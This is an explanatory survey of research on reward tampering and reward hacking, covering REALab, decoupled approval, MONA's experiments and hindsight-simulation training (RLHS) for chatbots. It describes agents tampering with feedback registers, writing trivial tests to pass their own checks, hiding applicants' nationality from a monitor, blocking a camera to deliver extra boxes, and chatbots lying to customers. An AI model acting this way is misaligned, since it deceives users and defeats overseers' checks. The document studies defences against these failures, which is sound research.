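### Experiments in REALab

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab the feedback passes through a register, a pair of blocks whose distance along one axis represents a number. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading too.

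In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The overseer is a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained beforehand, with direct access to the true rewards, to estimate the total reward each action would lead to. It was not trained to punish tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the overseer had written there.

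| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
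| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the top row gains nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a fair estimate of accidental disturbance. The decoupled policy gradient agent matches that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from using approval and optimising it one action at a time. An ordinary agent heads straight for the register and ignores the apples. An approval agent gathers apples and tampers only when its route brings it near the blocks, since it has no reason to create opportunities for later. Decoupling addresses the opportunities to tamper that the agent meets along the way, so it matters more in tasks where these are frequent.

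The tampering detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. But when Uesato and colleagues used its detections to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on detecting tampering.

A second task, in which agents collect good objects and avoid bad ones, is weak evidence about decoupling because the overseer did penalise tampering there, and all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. A better test of the theory used 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large bonuses that depended only on the state reached. The decoupled policy gradient agent earned at least 80% of the overseer's own return in all of them, while the ordinary policy gradient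 agent did so in 35%.

The REALab results go slightly beyond the theory, because tampering there doesn't exactly follow the additive assumption. But the tampering is still fairly harmless compared with what an agent might do to a person. Kumar and colleagues point out that moving the blocks can shift all later feedback by a constant, but can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only. They also had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents didn't discover tampering when the blocks were too far away. An assistant that talks to its overseer as part of its job would constantly have opportunities to tamper. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" test, because a method that fails there is unlikely to work in the real world, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

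### What the overseer has to foresee

The theory assumes that always taking the action with the highest approval also gives the highest true reward in the long run. In the experiments, an overseer trained on the true rewards came close to meeting this assumption. A human overseer would find that harder, and decoupling adds to the difficulty because the agent often doesn't carry out the action being rated. The overseer then has to imagine the action's consequences and can't learn from the result.

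An accurate forecast can still mislead an agent if it assumes the agent will behave better than it does. The overseer in REALab estimates what an action is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. For an agent that still makes mistakes, this overrates actions that leave no room for error, such as taking a short cut along a cliff edge. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect what the agent will actually do next, but that people may find it unnatural to keep adjusting their standards as the agent improves.

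The agents in the experiments also trained for about 100 million steps, far too many for a person to rate. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those systems did not separate the query from the action.

Larger actions would require fewer ratings and often be easier to judge. A person can say whether a robot should go to the door, but not whether it should turn a particular motor by two degrees. But one large action can include a long series of small ones, some of which may involve tampering.

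An overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues, whose method MONA does not draw a separate action for feedback, give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a match and which surprised human experts. An agent that depended on those experts' approval would have had little chance of learning the move. Decoupled approval has the same limit, and Farquhar and colleagues consider its assumptions stronger than MONA's.

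### Persuasion about one action

The assumption about corruption fails when tampering benefits some queries more than others. Suppose a shop's chatbot learns from a salesperson's ratings of its advice. If it puts the salesperson in a good mood, all the ratings may rise together, and the increase cancels out. But if it convinces the salesperson that extended warranties nearly always pay off, the rating for recommending a warranty rises while the rating for recommending a cheaper television stays the same. This changes their ranking, and drawing the query separately doesn't restore it.

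The behaviour that training reinforces then depends on whether the chatbot argued for warranties in a separate action. If it did, training favours recommending warranties but gives no credit for arguing. If the recommendation itself contains the argument, that action raises its own score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising, and concede that these actions make their assumption too strong for many real-world settings.

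Starting with an agent that rarely tampers helps less here than in the ten-point example, because the bonus there lasts for one step, while a persuaded salesperson usually stays persuaded. After one successful argument, every later query about warranties could get the full bonus, no matter how rarely the chatbot repeats the argument. With the numbers from the example, the favoured action would then average 10 points, compared with 1 for working. REALab's registers can't reproduce this kind of lasting, selective change, so the experiments don't show how well decoupled approval would work in this case.

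For a language model, the problem can arise without any earlier persuasion, because the overseer has to read an answer to rate it. A misleading answer can therefore raise its own score even if the model never gives it to a user. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related weakness in training on human preferences. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, people who choose those answers for their quality also train the reward model to score the promotion higher. This can happen even if no data is poisoned and the model never detects that it is in training. The distortion comes from the answer being judged, so it would be the same whichever answer the model had actually given.

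*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) drops the requirement that corruption be independent of what the overseer is judging. An adversary sees each honest yes-or-no label and may flip it. The adversary can flip only a fixed number of labels in total, and the learner knows an upper limit on that number. Such a limit suits occasional attacks or errors better than lasting persuasion, because an overseer whom the agent has persuaded can keep giving false labels for as long as training continues.

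## Rewarding each step on an overseer's forecast

In REALab, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training on approval one action at a time. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this the central idea of Myopic Optimisation with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Their overseer rates the action the agent takes, unlike the overseer in decoupled approval.

They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a shop's chatbot gets a good rating for a flattering reply. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps. At least two of the steps are needed for the high total reward, and no single step is enough. For example, a chatbot might talk a buyer out of reading reviews, then sell them a poor television at a price they would have refused had they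 read the reviews. A step is whatever the agent does before the environment responds or gives a reward, such as a click, a reply or an hour of work.

An agent has more ways to cheat over several steps than in one. Early steps can also weaken the checks on later ones, or lead to situations so unfamiliar that the overseer can no longer judge them. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks and leaves single-step hacks to other methods, assuming that single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually less dangerous.

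### The two objectives

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where E is an average over the ways the task might continue. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the reward for the immediate result and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, which reflects how the overseer expects the rest of the task to go. The agent still works through whole tasks during training, but the training algorithm treats each step as a complete task.

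Without approval, this would be the myopic agent in the corridor, which has no reason to walk towards a prize three squares away. Approval gives it a reason, because an overseer who can see the prize rewards each move towards it. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish this source of foresight from ordinary training, which reinforces an early action because it led to reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA reinforces the action only if the overseer expected it to help.

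An agent trained this way can still be very capable. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to collect, the MONA agent is itself optimal. If approval equals what an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step, it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, so it can improve on the expert's policy repeatedly.

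Both results measure success by the environment's reward, which may favor the wrong behavior. An overseer who perfectly forecast that reward, including the reward from hacks, would therefore teach the agent the same hacks as ordinary training. MONA's safety depends on the overseer either not foreseeing that a hack would increase the reward, or foreseeing it and disapproving.

### What each agent has a reason to control

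Farquhar and colleagues compare the two kinds of training with causal influence diagrams. They prove that when an ordinary agent chooses an action, it can have an incentive to control every state and reward from that step to the end of the task. A MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that step.

Such an incentive requires certain paths of arrows in the agent's diagram, and the proof consists of checking for them. In an ordinary agent's diagram, an action affects the next state, which affects later states, and each state affects a reward that the agent maximises. MONA's diagram has the same chain of states, but the agent does not maximise later rewards when it chooses an action, and no arrows lead from later states back to the present rewards.

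A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by disabling a camera now to collect false rewards later. But it may gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, because it can have an incentive to control the approval for that action.

The theorem also explains the main restriction on the overseer, which is that it must judge an action before seeing the result. If it waited, the diagram would need an arrow from later states to the present approval, and the agent could again gain by influencing those states.

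### Who may make the forecast

Approval can come from people's ratings or preferences, a model trained to predict them, a hand-written rule, or an AI judge that applies written principles. The agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives it another way to mislead the overseer within the step. Training doesn't have to happen in real time, so the forecast can take much longer than the action, as with a prediction market or a research project. In their post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah mention the option of spending thousands of person-hours on the likely consequences of one action.

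The ban on using actual outcomes also covers step scores calculated from the final result. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete the task and based approval on the outcome, multi-step hacking returned.

Shah, a co-author of the paper, would let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that a click opens. He thinks this is safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. Doing so is consistent with the theorem, because a MONA agent can already have an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces.

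The safest approach is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task themselves and approve an action only if it would help them do so. This is also the most restrictive approach, since it rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to estimate how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what the agent does next. People can usually evaluate a plan they could not have devised.

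A more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, would let the agent use still more strategies. But traders who noticed the beginning of a hack could correctly bet on a high reward without mentioning the hack, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve it.

### Writing tests and then code

In the first of their three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short programming problems. The agent first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment represents tasks where developers rely partly on an agent to measure its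 own success.

Ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the program also trained the choice of tests. This comparison is stricter than one between rewarding only the final result and rewarding each step. The ordinary agent also received feedback on each step, and it still learned to hack.

The reward for the tests had 0.1 times the weight of the reward for the program. The invented numbers below show the effect on each agent, leaving out discounting and the smaller parts of the reward.

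| Tests | Judge's score | Share the program passes | Total that ordinary training maximises | Reward that MONA uses for the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.795 | 0.095 |
| Trivial | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.090 | 0.090 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests over thorough ones, while MONA does the opposite. The judge's score can add at most 0.1 to the total in ordinary training, so trivial tests earn a higher total whenever they raise the share of tests passed by more than ten percentage points, even if the judge scores them zero.

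The two agents behaved as this calculation suggests. Over ten training runs for each method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward but did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had trained on. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned a constant.

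This doesn't fully explain why the MONA agent wrote good tests. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give MONA no reason to avoid it. Lindner, another co-author, agreed that training would then push the agent neither toward trivial tests nor away from them. He thinks the AI judge also gave slightly higher scores to fuller tests, despite its instructions, and that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial tests even before training. The team did not run a version that scored only correctness.

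Lindner thinks the judge's bias is realistic, because a person with an imperfect understanding of the task would also find ten identical tests odd. If he is right, MONA only needs the overseer to rate a hack's first step at least slightly below honest work, even without recognising the hack. In ordinary training, the later reward can outweigh even a large difference in approval.

The starting conditions were also artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the agent explored and learned.

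### Loan decisions under a monitor

The second experiment concerned an agent that might hide its reasons from a monitor. A language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and an AI monitor penalised any mention of it. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases. The agent received 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

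The ordinary agent scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, showing that its decisions depended on nationality. Its summaries conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

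The experiment is better evidence for short-sighted training than for the overseer's forecast. The monitor almost never penalized either agent, so it gave the MONA agent little guidance on how to write its summaries. The agent also got no reward for including the facts it would need for the decision. When Filan asked why it still did so well, Lindner suggested that the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts in each. Longer tasks, in which early steps need planning, would depend more on the quality of the overseer's forecast.

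### Camera Dropbox

The third experiment tests that quality directly in a simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent pushes boxes around a grid, usually four squares by four, and into a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box delivered, but the agent earns a reward of 1 for every box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

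Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward. An honest delivery that takes k moves earns 1 − 0.01k, and a hack that takes m moves earns 2 − 0.01m, so the hack earns more unless it takes at least 100 more moves than the honest delivery. A task lasts at most 50 moves, so an agent that plans far enough ahead always chooses the hack when it can complete it. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box, so under it the two-box hack earns 0 before the move penalty.

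Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval as a forecast of the intended reward an agent could still earn from each state by doing the task properly. To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added random noise to these forecasts. They also varied the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards. The method is MONA when the horizon is one step and ordinary reinforcement learning when it covers the whole task.

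With perfect forecasts, the one-step agent delivered a single box and left the camera alone, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy forecasts, the one-step agent failed more often. A wasted move lowers the true forecast by only one or two hundredths, and even modest noise can hide such a difference. A somewhat longer horizon helped because the agent could then anticipate the real reward for a delivery and relied less on the forecast. Even with heavy noise, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without any hacking.

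With horizons longer than those, the agent could plan far enough ahead to find the hack. In a version with four boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Outside such an experiment, designers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a short horizon to be safe.

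Removing the forecasts separated the effects of MONA's two parts. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy forecasts. In this environment, safety came from short-sighted training, while the forecasts mainly made the agent more competent, though bad forecasts could reduce both.

To test whether MONA avoided the hack only by leading the agent to explore other behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. With MONA, it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch, so the change in incentives was enough to prevent the hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and zero for MONA in the data Farquhar and colleagues released for networks trained from scratch.

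The simulated overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which is a generous assumption. Random noise is also a milder kind of error than flattery, which misleads buyers in a consistent direction that an agent can learn to rely on.

An agent with a longer horizon can earn less reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the one-step agent's short-sighted choice happens to lead to a good outcome. A shorter horizon isn't always safer either, since a short-sighted agent can similarly begin a long hack without planning the rest, if the first part already earns a high reward.

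### What an agent can still do within one step

MONA can't stop the shop's chatbot from flattering buyers if a single flattering reply is enough to win their approval. The agent in the programming experiment also found a hack that needed only a single step. On the second step, it sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but the designers had to notice the trick and penalise it themselves.

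Larger steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more room to cheat. Lindner told Filan that designers should choose the largest step in which they don't think the model could cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan they couldn't recover from. Finding that size would require analyzing possible threats and testing how well the overseer judges steps of different lengths. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the safe step might be very short for a system far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how short.

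Removing the incentive for a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear. Each step of a multi-step hack might happen to look best to the overseer. Or a model might have picked up its own goals in other parts of its training, and use one step to commit its later selves to them. MONA's training wouldn't encourage this, but it might not remove it either.

### Moves that no overseer foresees

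MONA gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't see how they would help, as with AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because an overseer who doesn't understand a strategy often can't tell whether it is brilliant or is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Go doesn't have this problem because the reward is for winning, so a surprising strategy that earns it is good.

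Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Human players wouldn't have chosen move 37, but Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, thought hard about it, and the commentators found it unusual without dismissing it. Filan argues that some of the opening moves Go programs later introduced are better examples, because people couldn't see their value from the moves alone. Even for those moves, looking about ten moves ahead was often enough, in a game that typically lasts around 200.

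Lindner replied that a team of experts debating each move might approve more of them than one expert would. He expects MONA agents to become significantly better than people at many tasks, but not to match the best that ordinary training could achieve with a well-specified reward. He gave the example of research, where he often recognises that a student's proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

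Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpassed that player. If the approval and the optimisation are exact, the theorem about experts guarantees that the program would play at least as well as the amateur, but not that it would play much better. Lindner liked the idea, though neither he nor Filan had run the experiment.

A MONA agent will also usually score lower than an ordinary one on the training reward, since only the ordinary agent maximises the total. In the programming experiment, developers needed separate tests to see that the MONA agent was better. Without such tests, they would have to accept a lower score for a benefit they couldn't measure.

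### Use since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, so they advised better monitoring first. They expected that advice to fail for more capable agents. In their example, an agent trained to make money online starts sending malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees some use in it.

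Their reason for waiting has since weakened. When a reader of the post asked why companies weren't already using the idea, Shah replied that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, and almost none over several steps. By October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, could cite reward hacking in recent frontier models, some of which had caused real incidents. They also describe models that learned to evade the monitors used in their training. Unlike MONA, their method confines what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training.

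No laboratory appears to have reported training a released model with MONA. Google DeepMind (2025) presented it in April as research into keeping AI systems' long-term planning understandable to people. Lindner told Filan that the usual training of chatbots on human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise each reply on its own. MONA would make a difference for agents with long tasks. Developers might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

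Such judgements take a lot of resources, and Lindner thinks they probably use more than the simpler training saves. In some experiments, though, MONA learned from less data because early approval led the agent to explore more promising states. He also said the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but hadn't achieved one. When they began, language-model agents were too weak to find reasonable strategies in the more complex tasks the team tried, so neither MONA nor ordinary training had much to reinforce. He expected such a demonstration to be much easier by mid-2025.

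## Judging simulated outcomes in hindsight

MONA keeps outcomes from the overseer, whereas Liang and colleagues, mainly at Princeton University, argue that the judge should see an outcome before judging, because people are harder to mislead about what has happened than about what might happen. They want to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, in which people rate or compare conversations right after they end. Like the buyer's rating of the shop's adviser, these judgements are forecasts that the AI has just had a chance to inflate.

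### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation ends at time k and the person then acts until time k + N. The hindsight value of what happens is the discounted sum of the person's own rewards:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the person does, and r measures how well this serves the person's preferences. EU(s, z) is the average of U when the world starts in state s and the person ends the conversation in the state of mind z, which includes their beliefs and perhaps their mood. The two ways of valuing the advice are then:

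Foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

Expected hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

The formulas differ only in where the state of the world comes from. In both, the advice can change z and so change what the person buys, which is the purpose of advice. In the foresight value, the advice also changes how likely the person thinks the purchase is to turn out well. In the hindsight value, the advice can't change the probability that a given purchase turns out well, provided the world model's beliefs don't depend on the conversation. If the world model is a language model, designers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

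For example, a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution. A purchase is worth 1 if the set has it and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop has one set, with no resolution listed, and one in ten such sets has 8K. The chatbot claims that this one does, so the buyer becomes 90% sure of it and buys the set. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A world model that puts the chance at 10% gives a hindsight value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chatbot had admitted that it didn't know, the buyer would have bought nothing, and both values would be 0. The claim therefore scores higher than the admission when judged by foresight, but lower when judged by hindsight.

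Liang and colleagues argue that the agent can't manipulate the world model's errors, because they don't depend on what the agent writes. But the agent can still profit from an error it didn't cause. If the world model wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60%, talking the buyer into that set would score 0.2, and training would favour doing so over honesty.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long the judge needs to wait. When the judge compares two policies over N steps, the measured difference in value is off from the full long-run difference by at most

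γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, this limit is about 6.3 for ten steps and 0.09 for fifty. The result covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes that the N steps unfold as they would in reality, so it doesn't limit the error from a bad simulation.

Some consequences of AI advice take a long time to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made them more productive early on but gradually eroded their expertise. A judge who saw only the first month would have approved of the AI. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for methods that track how users' judgements change.

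### From advice to training

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) puts the idea into practice in five steps:

1. A customer asks the chatbot for advice. The chatbot knows details of the products that the customer doesn't.
2. The customer chooses a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
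4. The customer, or another evaluator, judges the service in light of both the conversation and the outcome.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that it gives more of the advice that earned good judgements.

People can play the customer, but Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in training. The model reasoned in writing before choosing one of three products or none. It had a separate conversation with each of two stores' chatbots, then judged which store had served it better. They preferred comparisons to separate ratings because real customers tend to judge a service against earlier experiences.

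Liang and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots, each on 10,000 comparisons. They tried two main training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a reward model to predict the customer's preferences, then trains the chatbot on fresh conversations to score well with that model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons.

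### Shopping, restaurants and online courses

The chatbots gave advice in three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course platform. Each option had a price and eight attributes, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's wine list. A program described each attribute as good, bad or unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 descriptions of each kind of product.

In the shop, a customer who buys nothing gets a true utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. A suitable purchase scores 1 if price doesn't matter to the customer. If price does matter, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

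Liang and colleagues compared immediate feedback with two kinds of hindsight. Under partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information about the outcome, without the details of all the products they passed over. Under full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, the customer learns everything. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

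| Training algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| PPO | Hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. If all of them had bought something and none cared about price, a true utility of −0.71 would mean that only about one purchase in seven was suitable. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO when the feedback was immediate. With hindsight, both algorithms produced chatbots that helped on average. Liang and colleagues also report better results for hindsight than for immediate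 feedback in the restaurant and course settings.

Partial hindsight worked almost as well as full hindsight. Liang and colleagues conclude that customers' poor predictions were the main problem, more than their limited view of the products. But one of their examples shows what partial hindsight can miss. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two suitable ones, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it. It does have adjustable racks, so a customer who never learns about the cheaper one has no reason to complain. The purchase scores 0.81 in true utility, and the feedback doesn't discourage the chatbot from hiding a better option.

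The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. In this one, the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, replaced the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator of outcomes. Its simulations were less accurate, and true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. At least in this simple shop, hindsight feedback didn't require a world model stronger than the chatbot.

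It is less clear that the improvement came from prediction. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem for agents that choose actions by imagining the results. Researchers usually test such agents by removing the imagined results, which also removes a description of each option. The agent may have benefited from the description alone. The comparison between immediate feedback and hindsight has the same weakness, because the hindsight judge learns a fact about the television that the other judge never sees.

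The effects of training carried over, more weakly, to other tasks. On questions from HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the models that Liang and colleagues had trained with RLHF and reported that this training systematically makes models more indifferent to the truth.

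### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on people recruited online. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each chatbot. Every participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, non-buyers learned nothing new, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

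| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only these would have no reason to prefer the better one. Once participants knew the outcome, their rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their rating of the one trained with hindsight hardly changed. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher true utility, but Liang and colleagues found no significant link for the other chatbot. An early version of the paper also reports that the chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false statements in 80% of the scenarios, while the other made none.

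With 100 participants per chatbot, the differences in later ratings, utility and regret are far too large to be due to chance. But the study covered a narrow range of advice, because participants reacted to fixed replies that Liang and colleagues had generated in advance for ten scenarios. Participants also spent none of their own money, and the researchers set their requirements. The outcomes they saw were facts about the listed products, so the study tested a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight but not whether the simulations match what later happens to buyers.

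The study also suggests that simulated customers are easier to please than people. In the earlier simulations, the Llama-2-7B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback got a rating equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. People gave its Llama-3-8B counterpart 3.74. The chatbots differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, even a true agreement rate of 74% would produce a perfect score about one time in twenty.

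### What the world model was shown

The case for hindsight depends on what information the world model has, and two versions of the paper describe this differently. In the June 2025 version, a world model simulates whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, without privileged information about real outcomes. In the first version, from January 2025, Liang and colleagues write that "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome". A table in that version lists the product's arrival as the next state of the world and its revealed features as what the customer then sees. Both versions report the same scores for partial hindsight in the shop, so they appear to describe the same experiment.

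Both descriptions could be correct if Llama-3.1-70B read the true product listing and worked out from it whether the customer had got what they needed. Something like this seems necessary, because a program had chosen the features at random, and no world model could predict a particular television's resolution without information about it. The appendix of the later version prints the prompts for the customer's choice, comparison and rating, but no prompt for simulating the outcome.

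If the world model did read the listing, the experiments tested hindsight under very favourable conditions, because the listing existed before the conversation began and nothing the chatbot said could alter it. In that case, the results are good evidence that a judge who learns the facts about a purchase is hard to mislead, but much weaker evidence about world models that must predict something uncertain, such as whether the buyer will still like the television in a year.

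### When the agent's words reach the simulation

In the theory, the world model doesn't take the conversation as input, but the paper's pseudocode doesn't clearly keep it out. The simulator there computes the next state of the world from the current state, the latest action and the person's latest observation, which at the first step is the AI's message. A simulator built this way could predict the outcome without using the message, but the pseudocode doesn't require this.

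In the 8K example, such a leak could undo the benefit of hindsight. Suppose the chatbot's false claim raises the simulator's estimate from 10% towards the buyer's 90%.

| Simulator's estimate that the set has 8K | Hindsight value of the false claim | Hindsight value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ignores the claim) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% (accepts the claim as the buyer does) | 0.8 | 0 |

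A small leak does no harm here, because honesty still scores higher. Lying scores higher once the simulator moves more than halfway towards the buyer's belief. At 90%, the hindsight value equals the foresight value, so the simulator's prediction is as wrong as the buyer's and the simulation doesn't help. Training would also favour whatever wording moves the simulator most, so a small leak might grow.

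In the shop, the chatbot's words are easy to keep out of the simulator because the customer chooses one of four options. The simulator needs only that choice and a description of the product as input. Other kinds of advice are harder to reduce to a choice. If the chatbot explains how to mount the television on a wall, the outcome depends on the instructions, so the input has to include them. The designers could try to remove the chatbot's assurances that the method is safe, but these may be hard to separate from the instructions.

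Sometimes a real test can replace the simulation. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for code that fits a curve to some data. One of two programs fits the data perfectly but does badly on new data, and a person who sees only the first fit may prefer it. Running both programs on new data reveals the difference, and the AI's arguments for either program can't change the result.

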